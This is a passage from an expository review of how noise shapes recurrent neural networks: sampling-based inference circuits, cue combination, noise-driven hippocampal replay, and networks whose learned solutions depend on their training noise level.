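with τ = 100 ms and no connections from a unit to itself. The researchers fixed the reconstruction weights so that the posteriors contained correlations between causes, which independent noise in each unit cannot reproduce. After training, the means, standard deviations and correlations of the responses all closely matched the posterior.

A cost on one number, σ, was enough to control the variability in every direction. For a stable linear network with response covariance Σ, the feedback must satisfy

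I − W = (½ σ² I + S) Σ⁻¹

where S is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that its transpose is −S. Now add up the diagonal entries on both sides. With N units and no self-connections, the left side gives N. The term with S gives zero, which leaves

N/σ² = ½ × (sum of the inverse variances along the principal directions)

The cost of σ is therefore a cost on reliability in every direction of the network's activity, just as the free-energy argument requires.

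The matrix S changes how fast the network samples without changing the covariance. When Aitchison and colleagues added a term that rewarded an accurate estimate of the mean from a short stretch of activity, the correlation time fell from about 100 ms to about 20 ms, while the distribution of responses stayed the same. Rotation can produce this kind of speedup, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let each variable have variance 1 and a correlation that decays as e⁻ᵗ. If the state also rotates at ω radians per unit of time, the correlation becomes e⁻ᵗ cos ωt, and the area under it falls from 1 to 1/(1 + ω²). With ω = 2, estimating the mean equally well takes only a fifth of the time. The designed networks in the previous section had the same kind of circulation, which didn't change how often they visited each state in the long run.

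These experiments are the best evidence that something like sampling can arise without a loss that explicitly includes the posterior, though the free-energy argument shows that this loss comes close to including it. They are weaker evidence that the network benefits from the noise. Very low noise gives a very low reconstruction and sparseness cost, so the noise remains only because of the energy cost. Reducing the noise in the finished network should therefore improve its performance on the task.

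Aitchison and colleagues raise the same problem for the brain. The match with the posterior could be an "epiphenomenon" of saving energy, because it would appear even if later circuits used only the average activity. They suggest testing whether the brain spends extra energy to sample faster, and whether later circuits extract the uncertainty from the variability. Researchers are still studying how to distinguish sampling from other neural codes for probability, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) addresses how to design experiments for this purpose.

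### Circuits optimized for fast sampling

A sampler should be less certain about a blurred image than a sharp one. A linear network cannot do this, because its input changes the mean of its activity but not the covariance. Echeveste, Hennequin and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical-like dynamics in recurrent circuits optimized for sampling-based probabilistic inference*, trained a nonlinear circuit to vary its uncertainty with the image. The circuit models a small piece of visual cortex and has 50 excitatory units, each paired with an inhibitory unit. Each excitatory unit represents the strength of an edge-like feature at one orientation.

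The target distribution is the posterior over the feature strengths. For one feature with a prior variance of 1 and pixel noise of variance 1, the posterior variance at contrast c is 1/(1 + c²), which falls from 1 for a blank image to 0.5 at full contrast. The circuit receives the same noise whatever the image, so it has to adjust the variability of its own activity. It can do this because a unit's firing rate rises faster than linearly with its membrane potential. A stronger input moves the units to a steeper part of this curve, which changes the Jacobian and therefore how much feedback amplifies or damps the noise.

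The circuit's connections depended only on cell type and the difference in preferred orientation, which left 15 numbers to train, four of them describing the noise. The loss compared the means, variances and covariances of the responses with more than 6,000 target values, and it also rewarded speed. The training images were one patch at five contrasts. The trained circuit closely matched the posteriors for these images and did about as well on 500 new patches, many with several dominant orientations, but its negative correlations were consistently weaker than the target's.

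As a control, Echeveste and colleagues trained the same kind of circuit to match only the means. Its average responses changed with the image as they should, but its variability hardly changed. The full circuit therefore learned to produce the matching covariances from its noise, rather than getting them automatically from its architecture.

The circuit also sampled about ten times faster than Langevin samplers with the same noise and time constant. For these Gaussian targets, a Langevin sampler is a linear recurrent network whose activity looks statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. The researchers built one for each contrast. In the trained circuit, inhibition lags behind excitation, which creates oscillations at the gamma frequencies seen in visual cortex. These oscillations reduce the area under the correlation curve, as the rotation above does, if a full cycle fits within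 the roughly 35 ms over which the correlation decays. Soo and Lengyel (2022), in *Auxiliary neurons in optimized recurrent neural circuit speed up sampling-based probabilistic inference*, report that extra neurons can speed up such circuits further.

Fast sampling also led to the prediction that, when a new image appears, real neurons whose steady response changes more should show a larger brief overshoot. Just after the change, a running average of the samples still includes some for the old image, and the overshoot can correct this bias. Echeveste and colleagues found the predicted relation in published recordings from the visual cortex of awake monkeys. Across 1,280 pairs of cells and images, the change in steady response explained about a third of the variance in overshoot. Theories in which neurons signal prediction errors also predict overshoots, so the recordings support the sampling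 account but don't rule out those theories.

### Combining two cues

Ichikawa and Kataoka (2021), in *Dynamical Mechanism of Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference Under Probabilistic Population Codes*, give the most detailed account of how a trained network controls the spread of its samples. Their networks estimate one quantity, such as the position of a bird, from two unreliable cues, such as its appearance and its song. If the cues have means μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B², the posterior is Gaussian, with

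mean = (σ_B² μ_A + σ_A² μ_B)/(σ_A² + σ_B²), 1/variance = 1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²

With variances of 1 and 4, for example, the first cue gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the posterior variance is 0.8.

Each cue reaches the network through 100 input units with Poisson-distributed activity. A more reliable cue produces stronger activity, with a gain g equal to 1/σ². The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so a more reliable cue also gives a noisier input. Doubling both gains doubles the input variance but halves the posterior variance, so the network has to make its output less variable when its input becomes more variable.

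The recurrent network has 300 leaky ReLU units and receives input for 80 steps. Training compares the histogram of its outputs over those steps with the posterior. A second network with the same number of units but no feedback was trained on the same task.

The feedforward network solves the problem through sparse activity. Its input weights are negative on average and its biases are positive, so a higher gain pushes most hidden units towards or below their threshold. Fewer units are then active, and the hidden layer fluctuates less. For example, if a higher gain doubles the variance of a unit's pre-activation from 1 to 2 and moves its mean from 1 to −2, the variance of the unit's output falls from 0.75 to about 0.05, according to the ReLU formulas in the first section.

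When its inputs are held constant, the recurrent network settles at a fixed point, which is different for each combination of posterior mean and standard deviation. Random inputs make the hidden state fluctuate around that point. The spread of the output depends on the size of the fluctuations and their direction relative to the readout.

When the posterior is narrow, the output variance depends most on the direction of the hidden fluctuations. Their size follows the input noise, so they get smaller as the posterior gets wider, although the output variance needs to grow. But the two largest components of the fluctuations are almost perpendicular to the readout and hardly affect the output. The third to fifth components do affect it, and the network changes their angle to the readout. For a readout of length 1, a fluctuation with a standard deviation of 1 contributes 0.17 to the output's standard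 deviation at an angle of 80° and 0.5 at 60°. Turning the fluctuation from 80° to 60° therefore makes the output variance it produces more than eight times larger, even if its size stays the same.

When the posterior is wide, the Jacobian mainly determines the spread of the samples. Its largest eigenvalue at the fixed point rises with the width of the posterior, so deviations fade more slowly and accumulate. If a deviation keeps a fraction λ of its size at each step and every step adds noise of variance q, the long-run variance is q/(1 − λ²), which is about 2.3q for λ = 0.75 and 10q for λ = 0.95.

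The recurrent networks reproduced the posterior's standard deviation significantly more accurately than the feedforward ones, but were not significantly more accurate for its mean. The advantage remained when Ichikawa and Kataoka gave the feedforward network 750 units to equalize the number of weights. They found that recurrent networks trained to sample estimated the mean better than those trained to output it directly. The main accuracy comparison used only three networks of each kind, so differences of this size need to be replicated. The evidence for the two mechanisms is also correlational. One could test them by rotating the readout, or by changing the leading eigenvalue while keeping the fixed point in place.

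### What the cue networks leave open

Ichikawa and Kataoka deliberately gave these networks no internal noise, so all the randomness comes from the Poisson inputs. These inputs also carry the information about the cues and their reliability, so it is hard to tell what the randomness itself contributes. In a network with both internal noise and Poisson inputs, variability that looks like internal sampling could be input noise passing through. One could separate the two by replacing the Poisson inputs with their averages and adding internal noise of various sizes. If the outputs still followed the posterior, internal noise would be enough to generate the samples.

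Matching the posterior is also less demanding than it sounds, because the loss uses a histogram, which ignores the order of the outputs. A network could produce the same histogram without randomness by sweeping smoothly through the range, slowly through probable values and quickly through improbable ones. A chaotic network might also produce it. The researchers checked that the outputs looked irregular rather than periodic, which rules out a simple sweep. The correlation time would show how many independent samples the 80 steps contain.

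Comparing only the mean and variance is an even weaker test. A variable that is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian. This isn't a problem for a linear network with Gaussian noise, because its responses must be Gaussian. The nonlinear circuits need a separate check of the distribution's shape.

More convincing evidence would come from a feature that sampling predicts but the network was not trained to produce. *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* proposes one for spiking circuits that store prior knowledge in their recurrent connections. Sampling in these circuits creates differential correlations, fluctuations shared across neurons that resemble the effect of a small change in the stimulus. The stored prior determines the size of these correlations, so changing what an animal expects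 should change them in a predictable way.

### Which networks can sample complex distributions

Gaussian posteriors are easy targets. Chen, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive probabilistic sampling in recurrent neural networks*, asked which networks could sample from almost any distribution. In Langevin sampling, a network's average motion has to equal the score. The range of functions that its average motion can take therefore limits the distributions it can sample. They compared three arrangements, where φ is the nonlinear function and I a constant input:

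| Where the samples appear | Average motion | Functions available to match the score |
|---|---|---|
| In the units, as synaptic currents v | −v + W φ(v) + I | A fixed set: each current and its φ |
| In the units, as firing rates r | −r + φ(W r + I) | Adjustable, but only one per unit |
| In separate outputs x that read out many units | −x + V φ(U x + I) | Adjustable, one for each hidden unit |

The score of a distribution with two peaks is zero at three points, the two peaks and the dip between them. With a single ReLU unit, the average motion in either of the first two arrangements consists of two straight pieces, so it can cross zero at most twice and can't produce both peaks, whatever the weights. In the third arrangement, more hidden units add more pieces, so the average motion can follow the score arbitrarily closely.

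Chen and colleagues prove this for the third arrangement, which they call a reservoir-sampler network. Their proof requires a smooth, positive density that falls off at least exponentially far from the center, and a score that grows no faster than some power of the distance. With enough hidden units, some choice of weights and noise then makes the average squared error in the score as small as required. The recurrent weight matrix is the product of U and the readout V, so it has low rank, like the matrices in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*.

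The negative result for the first arrangement is less general. It shows that the average motion cannot approach certain scores. The researchers conclude that the network cannot sample the corresponding distributions by assuming that any circulation runs at right angles to the slope of the density. That assumption holds near fixed points, where one can treat the network as linear, but not everywhere. Circulation that breaks the assumption might allow a network to sample from a distribution whose score it cannot match.

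In simulations with ReLU units, the reservoir-sampler network reproduced a two-peaked distribution that the two simpler networks could not. With tanh units, the simpler networks also succeeded, because the score of this distribution is a combination of x and a tanh function. All three networks were then trained on handwritten digits, each reduced to 300 numbers. At the lowest noise level in training, the error kept falling for the reservoir-sampler network and stayed flat for the others.

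The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Chen and colleagues found such weights by training a feedforward network to match the score and then converting it into a recurrent one. Their preliminary attempts on high-dimensional distributions with heavy tails failed. The proof also requires the noise to be adjustable, and training the input weights in Torre and colleagues' networks allows some of this adjustment.

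### Training on whole distributions of responses

*Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) trained recurrent networks on a target distribution that a mean and variance clearly cannot describe adequately. In the task, a person sees two colored items, waits, is cued to one of them and reports its color. People sometimes report the color of the other item, called a swap error, so their answers cluster around two colors.

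Suppose 80% of answers are 0 and 20% are 10. A Gaussian with the same mean (2) and standard deviation (4) would put 56% of the answers between 1 and 9, where there are none.

Radmard and colleagues avoided this problem with a method from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. For each trial, they drew an answer from the desired distribution and gradually corrupted it with noise. They then trained the network to reverse the corruption step by step during the delay after the cue. The network receives fresh noise at each step, and its output at the end of the delay is the answer. Each trial therefore yields one sample, whereas Langevin sampling yields one at every time step. In replay, the sample is the whole sequence, according to *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*.

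The trained networks reproduced the two clusters and, for most trials, the increase in swap errors when the items are close together. Removing the noise from a trained network made it answer correctly again. In a network trained only to answer correctly, neither raising the noise above the training level nor placing the items closer together than in training produced a second cluster.

Together, the two manipulations are stronger evidence than a matched histogram. The first shows that the swap errors depend on the noise while the network runs. The second shows that the weights must also turn that noise into a choice between two answers. Removing the noise makes the network better at the memory task but worse at reproducing human answers, so whether noise helps again depends on the measure.

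The networks' activity also resembled recordings from monkeys doing a similar task. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the activity patterns for the two items lie in perpendicular planes before the cue and in parallel planes after it. Networks trained with a realistic rate of swap errors reproduced this rapid change, but networks trained only for accuracy did not fully do so. The training answers came from a statistical model of human behavior rather than directly from people, and the networks learned a distribution of errors, not a posterior over what the colors might have been. Radmard and colleagues also report that the method can train a network to sample the posterior in a cue-combination task, but they have not yet analyzed how that network does it.

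## Noise as the drive for replay without input

Most of the sampling networks in the previous section had an input that set the distribution to sample from. Noise can also keep a network active when it has no input. Replay is activity that arises without input and resembles the activity during a task. For example, during sleep the hippocampus represents sequences of locations that resemble the paths an animal took while awake.

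Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sufficient Conditions for Offline Reactivation in Recurrent Neural Networks* why replay can appear in networks not trained to produce it. A network trained under noise has to learn to correct for the noise. When the input stops, the noise and the correction together move the hidden state through regions it visited during training.

### From correcting noise to wandering

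Suppose a network has to report an animal's position from its velocity alone. Krishna and colleagues split each update of the hidden state into parts:

h(t+1) = h(t) + c(h(t)) + m(t) + s z(t)

Here m uses the velocity to follow the animal's movement, c is a correction that depends only on the hidden state, and s z is the injected noise. The argument has four steps.

1. The error at the next step has three sources: a mismatch between m and the animal's movement, old noise that c fails to remove, and new noise that nothing can remove yet. The total error is at most the sum of the three, so one can choose m and c separately.
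2. The best m changes the readout by exactly as much as the animal's movement changes the target.
3. The best c subtracts the noise one would expect, given the hidden state. The network has no direct access to the noise, but noise has probably pushed an unusual hidden state away from more common ones. For Gaussian noise, the best correction is c(h) = s² × d log p(h)/dh, where p is the density of hidden states during the task.
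4. When the animal is still, the velocity is zero and m disappears. The hidden state then follows h(t+1) = h(t) + s² × d log p(h)/dh + s z(t).

The last equation is Langevin sampling with half the required noise variance. Krishna and colleagues therefore double the noise variance during replay, which makes the hidden state visit each place as often as it did during the task.

For example, a single unit might have activity with mean 0 and variance 1 during the task, and receive noise of variance 0.01 at each step. The best correction removes about 1% of the activity at each step. Without input, the unit follows h(t+1) = 0.99 h(t) + 0.1 z(t), which has a long-run variance of about 0.5. Doubling the noise variance raises this to about 1, as in the task. With no noise, the activity fades to 0. In this account, noise moves the activity, and the correction keeps it within states familiar from the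 task.

The argument's sufficient conditions for replay are demanding: the network solves its task almost perfectly, its input carries only changes in the variable, and the animal's positions have the same distribution at all times. The derivation also optimizes each step in isolation and minimizes only an upper bound on the error. That bound penalizes noise in every direction of the hidden state, including noise that never reaches the output and so doesn't affect the task. A trained network may therefore leave some directions uncorrected, and noise could build up there during replay.

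### Replaying positions and head directions

Krishna and colleagues tested the theory with networks of 512 ReLU units that received the velocity of a simulated animal in a square box. The targets were the activities of 512 simulated place cells, each most active near one location. The noise entered after the ReLU, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step. After training, the researchers set the velocity to zero, doubled the noise variance and decoded positions from the most active outputs.

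The decoded positions moved smoothly and covered the box, though less evenly than during the task. In another version, the animal kept mostly to a ring around the center during training, and the decoded positions during replay were also concentrated there. Replay also followed the training distribution in gated recurrent networks.

Both results also held without the doubled noise. In the theory, multiplying the training noise variance by k gives a long-run density proportional to p^(2/k), which is p² when k = 1. Squaring a uniform density leaves it uniform, so networks trained on the whole box are a weak test of the doubling. The ring is a better test, because replay should keep more tightly to it at lower noise. Measuring the width of the ring at several noise levels would test the formula.

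In the second task, networks of 128 units tracked a simulated animal's head direction from its turning speed. Their hidden states lay on a ring during both the task and replay, with similar distributions of directions. When the animal turned mostly counterclockwise in training, replay also tended to turn that way, but less clearly and with reversals. The theory does not explain this tendency because it covers how often the network visits each state, not in what order.

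### Noise in training and noise in replay

The researchers also trained position networks without noise. They report three of the four possible combinations:

| Noise in training | Noise in replay | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Smooth paths that explore widely |
| No | No | Each path explores a smaller area |
| No | Yes | Erratic paths with large jumps |
| Yes | No | Not reported |

Variance within each run was lower in networks that never received noise. Krishna and colleagues measured it over the second half of 2,000-step runs, so it reflects lasting exploration and not just the first few moves. These networks still matched the task's distribution of positions well, but that comparison is less informative about whether noise drives replay, because it pools positions from 200 runs. If each run settled near a different place, together they could cover the box even though no single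 run went far.

Adding noise only during replay did not solve the problem, because successive positions were much further apart than in networks trained with noise. Noise during replay therefore widens exploration, but the network must be trained with noise to keep the paths smooth.

The missing combination is training with noise and replay without it, which would test most directly whether replay depends on noise. If the theory is right, the activity in each run should drift towards a peak of p and stop there.

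### Paths that lead somewhere

The theory assumes that an animal's positions have the same distribution at all times, which is not true when the animal is walking towards a goal. In the workshop paper *RNN Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez and Baraniuk (2024) worked out the correction for simple random walks. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) give the details in *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay*.

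One example is a noisy walk from around 0 towards a goal at 5, with an average position of 5(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) at time t. The average is about 2 at t = 0.25 and 4.3 at t = 1. If the network's estimate is 3, the best correction pulls it back at t = 0.25 and forward at t = 1. The correction depends on the time as well as the estimate, so the network also has to keep track of time.

For Gaussian walks, the correction at any given time is still a linear function of the hidden state. This suggests a leaky update, which keeps a fraction κ of the old hidden state:

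h(t+1) = κ h(t) + ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t) + noise)

Networks with a leak learned to track position better than networks without one, especially when they received the velocity on only some steps. Krishna and colleagues' position networks already had a leak, with each unit keeping 80% of its activity.

Noise has a smaller role in replaying such walks. The correction alone moves the hidden state towards the goal, and the noise mainly makes the paths differ. Once the hidden state reaches the goal, it tends to stay there.

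Adaptation, a form of negative feedback that builds up while a unit stays active and then reduces its activity, can make replay leave a state where it has settled. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* tests this in networks trained on paths through a T-shaped maze and along the sides of a triangle, where each path ran from one corner to another and stopped. With adaptation added after training, replay could continue to further corners, but it took longer to reach each one. In a task where all paths led to the center of a box, adaptation sped up the approach because the feedback and the correction pushed activity in the same direction.

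The first analysis of adaptation, in February 2026, contained an equation in which adaptation wrongly reversed the sign of the score, which would drive the hidden state towards less probable places. The November version restores the sign and shows the feedback competing with the score. This competition fits the slower approach in the maze and the triangle.

Their other addition is momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous one and turns the dynamics into underdamped Langevin dynamics. Replay with momentum reached its endpoints in up to 30% less time than the original paths. Estimates of replay speed in the brain range from roughly the original speed to about 20 times faster, so momentum may account for only part of the speedup.

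The noise level affected these comparisons. Replay worked best without the doubled variance, contrary to the theory for unchanging distributions. When the researchers let the momentum setting also scale the noise, replay resembled the original paths more closely, but they attributed the improvement to the change in noise. A fair test of momentum or adaptation therefore has to keep the noise level fixed.

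### Rare events in a network trained without noise

Adaptation can move a network from state to state even without noise. The network in *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* works this way, and noise changes which states it visits. The network has one unit per event. Each unit has a support vⱼ, which changes according to

dvⱼ = (1/τ) (g_β βⱼ + g_w Σᵢ wᵢⱼ oᵢ − g_a aⱼ − vⱼ + g_I Iⱼ) dt + σ dWⱼ

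The bias βⱼ reflects how common event j is, and the weight wᵢⱼ reflects how often it follows event i. The term aⱼ is adaptation, Iⱼ is the external input, and the constants g set the strength of each term. The last term is noise of size σ, and τ is 10 ms. A softmax turns the supports into outputs oⱼ, and the unit with the largest support determines the current event. That unit's adaptation builds up until another unit has the largest support.

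The network learns by a local Hebbian rule, which sets each weight from the activity of the two units it connects:

βⱼ = log pⱼ, wᵢⱼ = log (Pᵢⱼ/(pᵢ pⱼ))

Here pⱼ is a running average of unit j's activity, and Pᵢⱼ is a running average of how often i and j are active in succession. With base-10 logarithms, the weight is 1 when one event follows another ten times as often as expected by chance.

The training sequences come from two groups of common events and two chains of rare ones, with N events in each group or chain. Within a common group, the next event is almost always a random choice among the other members, while a rare chain always runs in the same order. With this structure, rare events make up exactly 1/N of all events. Training uses 6,000 events at ten per second, with the noise off.

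The running averages fade over 10 to 60 seconds, so the final weights mostly reflect the last few hundred events. The expected number of visits in the table can be calculated from the printed settings.

| N | Share of rare events | Visits to a common event per visit to a rare one | Memory of the running averages | Expected visits to each rare event in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 100 events | 2.0 |
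| 10 | 10% | 9 | 350 events | 1.8 |
| 15 | 6.7% | 14 | 600 events | 1.3 |

At N = 10, the full training sequence contains each rare event about 30 times on average. The network therefore has little evidence about rare events largely because its memory is short, rather than because it was trained for too short a time.

After training, the weights are fixed, and the network receives a brief cue and runs for 30 seconds. Without noise, it falls into a periodic loop. Two networks at N = 10 fail in opposite ways. One always follows its strongest transition and skips many common events, so rare events take up too much of the loop. The other stays within a group of common events. Where it could enter a rare chain, its weight to the first rare event is 0.59 and its weight to a competing common event is 0.19, but the rare event's low bias outweighs this difference. With σ = 25, the share of rare events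 is close to correct in both networks, because noise sometimes lets a weaker candidate win.

The researchers measure accuracy in two ways. The occurrence deviation is the share of rare events in replay minus their true share, so it is positive when replay contains too many. The occurrence divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of four transition frequencies in replay from the true ones, and is zero for a perfect match. The transitions are common to common, common to rare, rare to rare and rare to common, with true frequencies at N = 10 of 89%, 1%, 9% and 1%, respectively. Neither measure detects rare events in the wrong order, since a jump from one rare event to the wrong next one still counts as rare to rare.

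At N = 5, the researchers tried noise levels from 0 to 100 and found the smallest occurrence deviation, 0.0143, at σ = 24. This is 1.4 percentage points from the true share of 20%. The divergence was lowest in the same range, and much stronger noise made both measures worse. If τ is in seconds, noise at σ = 24 would by itself make each support fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.7.

### What a sweep of the noise level can show

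The sweep varies the noise while keeping the weights fixed, so it shows that noise improves replay in the finished network. Without noise, no tested value of four other parameters gave accurate results on both measures, but with moderate noise, a range of values did at all three rarities.

If a network produces too few rare events without noise, finding a noise level that gives the right share is weak evidence about what it has learned. Very strong noise makes all events almost equally likely, and half of the events are rare, so their share rises towards 50%. If the share changes smoothly with the noise, some level in between must give exactly the right share. The network that started with too many rare events is better evidence, because nothing guaranteed that noise would first lower their share. The divergence is also a stricter test than the share of rare events, because strengthening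 the biases at high noise restored that share but not the frequencies of the four kinds of transition.

Noise helps in this task because the true transitions within a common group are equally likely, so evening out the learned differences between them brings replay closer to the true probabilities. If three transitions instead had probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the same noise might make replay too even.

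The researchers also needed the true frequencies to find the best noise level. An animal or a network with only its own experience could not choose the level this way. In a further test, they trained 27 configurations that varied some of the fixed settings. Without noise, the average errors in the share of rare events ranged from 0.04 to 0.42. At each configuration's best noise level, none exceeded 0.022. Besides the noise level, they also adjusted the adaptation time, shortening it from 250 ms in training to 50 ms in replay because this improved the results.

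A stronger test would be to choose one noise level using some networks, then apply it unchanged to new networks and new worlds. It would also be useful to compare noisy replay with sequences generated directly from the transition frequencies in the training data. If the two were equally accurate, the noise would only be helping the network express what it had learned. Reliably better accuracy from noisy replay would support the researchers' suggestion that noise compensates for limited experience.

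A network can depend on noise during replay without having learned to use it. The network for rare events receives noise only after its weights are fixed, so its best noise level cannot be a result of learning to handle noise. The experimenters add the noise and choose its level. They also choose the level in Krishna and colleagues' networks, but there training can adapt the weights to it. Krishna and colleagues' theory predicts a correction proportional to the noise variance, so a network trained with twice the variance should pull its hidden state back towards familiar states about twice as strongly, as long as the noise barely changes the density p.

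One test of this theory, which doesn't require finding a best noise level, is to train several networks at different noise levels, remove the noise and the input, and push each network's hidden state slightly away from the states it visits during the task. If training has shaped the correction as the theory predicts, the hidden state should return to those states faster in networks trained with more noise.

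## Noise as a condition the network has adapted to

In Krishna and colleagues' theory of replay, a network trained under noise learns a correction matched to that noise. For many of the networks that neuroscientists use, part of what they learn is correct only while the noise is on. The more common view, that training noise is only a regulariser that one can switch off after training, has good mathematical support but does not hold for these networks.

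### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when one adds noise to the inputs of a network without feedback. Take one input x, one output y(x) and a target t, and add a random number ξ with mean 0 and variance η² to the input. For small noise,

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + y′ ξ + ½ y″ ξ²

where y′ and y″ are the slope and curvature of the output. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in η²,

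average squared error ≈ (y − t)² + η² (y′)² + η² (y − t) y″

After training, a flexible enough network's outputs differ from the average target by an amount of order η². The last term is then of order η⁴, so Bishop drops it, leaving the ordinary error plus a penalty on steep slopes. Training with weak noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise but with this penalty added.

For example, suppose y = w x has to reproduce an input of variance 1. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the input changes the best weight from w = 1 to w = 0.8. With w = 0.8, the mean squared error is 0.20 with the noise on and 0.04 with it off, so removing the noise helps even though the weight is adapted to it.

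*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to noise in the hidden state. In its expansion, weak noise of size ε adds ½ ε² (Q + R) to the average loss. R measures how strongly the noise from each step affects the final loss after the Jacobians of the later steps have amplified or damped it. Q measures the average shift that noise causes where the dynamics are curved. R shrinks in proportion to the time step and Q in proportion to its square, so for small steps the noise mainly penalizes large Jacobians. The proof requires smooth dynamics, which excludes ReLU.

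In one test, networks of 128 units read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps. The researchers switched off the injected noise for testing. On clean images, the network trained with noise was right 99.1% of the time and the one trained without it 99.2%. When the researchers added strong random noise to the images, the figures were 73.5% and 47.1%, so the benefit of training with noise remained after the injected noise was switched off.

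Another of their theorems describes a case where removing the noise could do harm. If a small deviation grows at rate a without noise, adding noise proportional to its size, with strength σ, changes its long-run growth rate to a − ½σ². With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.6, the noise makes the deviation shrink at a rate of 0.08. This stabilization requires noise whose size depends on the hidden state. Noise of a fixed size affects two nearby hidden states equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

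### Lasting effects in a linear network

The October 2026 theory by Vastola and Rajan shows how much noise can change what even a linear network learns. Their network is trained to keep a sum that fades at rate c*. From the start of training, weights along noisier directions of the hidden state grow more slowly. With c* and the network's leak both equal to 1 and no penalty on the weights, the growth rate is 0.31 for a direction with noise variance 1 and 0.12 for one with variance 4. The growth is exponential, so the quieter direction soon dominates.

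The noise also makes the input weights grow and the readout weights shrink, which amplifies the signal before the noise can corrupt it. A penalty on large weights limits this amplification, and if the noise is then strong enough, the best solution is to output nothing. For a penalty of 0.2, their formula gives a threshold noise variance of about 2.15.

If the input and readout weights are fixed, training can change only how fast the sum fades. The best rate is

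c = c* √(1 + σ²) / (2 − √(1 + σ²))

where σ² is the noise variance. With c* = 1, the best rate is 1.27 at σ² = 0.25 and 2.41 at σ² = 1, and it grows without limit as σ² approaches 3. A network trained under noise thus forgets too quickly, because a shorter memory accumulates less noise.

Removing the noise improves performance but does not restore the correct rate. For the network trained at σ² = 1, the loss falls from 0.164 to 0.061. Vastola and Rajan conclude that noise leads to different solutions, not necessarily better ones. A network can do worse without noise only if its average output depends on the noise level, which requires a nonlinearity.

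### Networks that work best near their training noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan trained networks on several tasks, froze the weights and varied the noise. When they had injected the noise before the nonlinear function, performance usually peaked at a nonzero noise level. They call this a noise preference.

| Task | Network | Noise in training (standard deviation) | Best noise level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
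| Sine or tanh of a constant input | 100 recurrent units | 0.1 | At or near the training level |
| Steering a particle through a maze | 672 recurrent units | 0.089 | Near the training level |
| Six cognitive tasks | Recurrent | 0.1 | Nonzero, but further below the training level |
| Tracking position from speed and heading | Recurrent | 0.1 | Nonzero, but further below the training level |
| Sine | No feedback, two layers of 100 units | 0.1 | Nonzero |

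In the function task, the network received a number for 100 steps and had to output that number's sine or tanh at the end. In a harder version, the researchers could read the output at any time in the last 30 steps. The maze network controlled the particle's velocity, paused at each junction and corrected for random pushes. The cognitive tasks required a response towards or away from a stimulus, either immediately, after a fixed delay or after a memory period.

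Networks trained on the function task with post-activation noise worked best without noise, at four training noise levels spanning several orders of magnitude. The location of the noise therefore matters more than its presence in training.

The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The bias is the difference between the average output and the target, and the variance measures the scatter around that average. In the function networks with pre-activation noise, the output variance grew roughly in proportion to the noise variance, as expected. The bias was smallest near the training noise level and large both without noise and with much stronger noise. With post-activation noise, the bias barely changed.

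A simple model reproduces this pattern. Let v be the noise variance, and suppose the average output shifts in proportion to v. If training has cancelled the shift at noise variance v₀,

mean squared error = b² (v − v₀)² + a v

where b sets the size of the shift and a the growth of the scatter. The minimum is at v = v₀ − a/(2b²), slightly below the training level, or at zero if this value is negative. With b = 10, a = 0.2 and a training noise of standard deviation 0.1, the typical error is 0.10 without noise and 0.045 at the training level. If the same network had trained with a standard deviation below about 0.03, it would do best without noise.

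Eckstein and Srinivasan observed both features. The best noise level was slightly below the level with the smallest bias, and the preference disappeared when the training noise was very weak. The model also shows why Bishop's result doesn't rule out a noise preference. Removing the noise reduces the error from scatter by a v₀ but increases the error from bias by b² v₀². Bishop's expansion keeps first-order terms in v₀ and drops second-order ones, which is justified only when the noise is weak.

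The noise did not make the function networks more accurate. Even at the noise level where each performed best, networks trained with more noise performed worse. Every training and test batch came from the same distribution, so there was no overfitting for a regulariser to prevent. In the maze task, though, weaker noise led to sudden explosions in the loss during training. The noise stabilised that network's training, and the trained network performed best only with noise present.

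### From a shift in activity to a wrong answer

The bias comes from the rectifier effect described in the first section, where noise raises the average output of a ReLU unit whose average input is near the threshold. When the average input is at the threshold, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the unit's average output by 0.04. If 25 such units each feed the network's output with a weight of 0.1, together they raise it by 0.1, and training compensates by lowering the output's bias term by 0.1. When the noise stops, the extra activity disappears but the bias term stays lowered, so the output is 0.1 too low.

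Noise can also shift the average output of units that are not rectifiers. A tanh unit near its upper limit damps upward fluctuations more than downward ones, so noise lowers its average output. In the middle of its range, the upward and downward fluctuations cancel.

In a recurrent network, these shifts feed back and move the point around which the hidden state settles. Eckstein and Srinivasan calculated this movement for the function networks:

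1. For each input, they searched for the hidden state that changes least in one step without noise.
2. They repeated the search with the nonlinear function replaced by its average over 300 random draws of the training noise.
3. They multiplied the difference between the two hidden states by the readout weights to get the predicted shift in the output.

The predicted shifts closely followed the errors that the networks made without noise, including how those errors varied across inputs, even though the calculation leaves out fluctuations in the activity that the units send one another. The calculation uses only the weights and the training noise level, with nothing adjusted to fit the errors.

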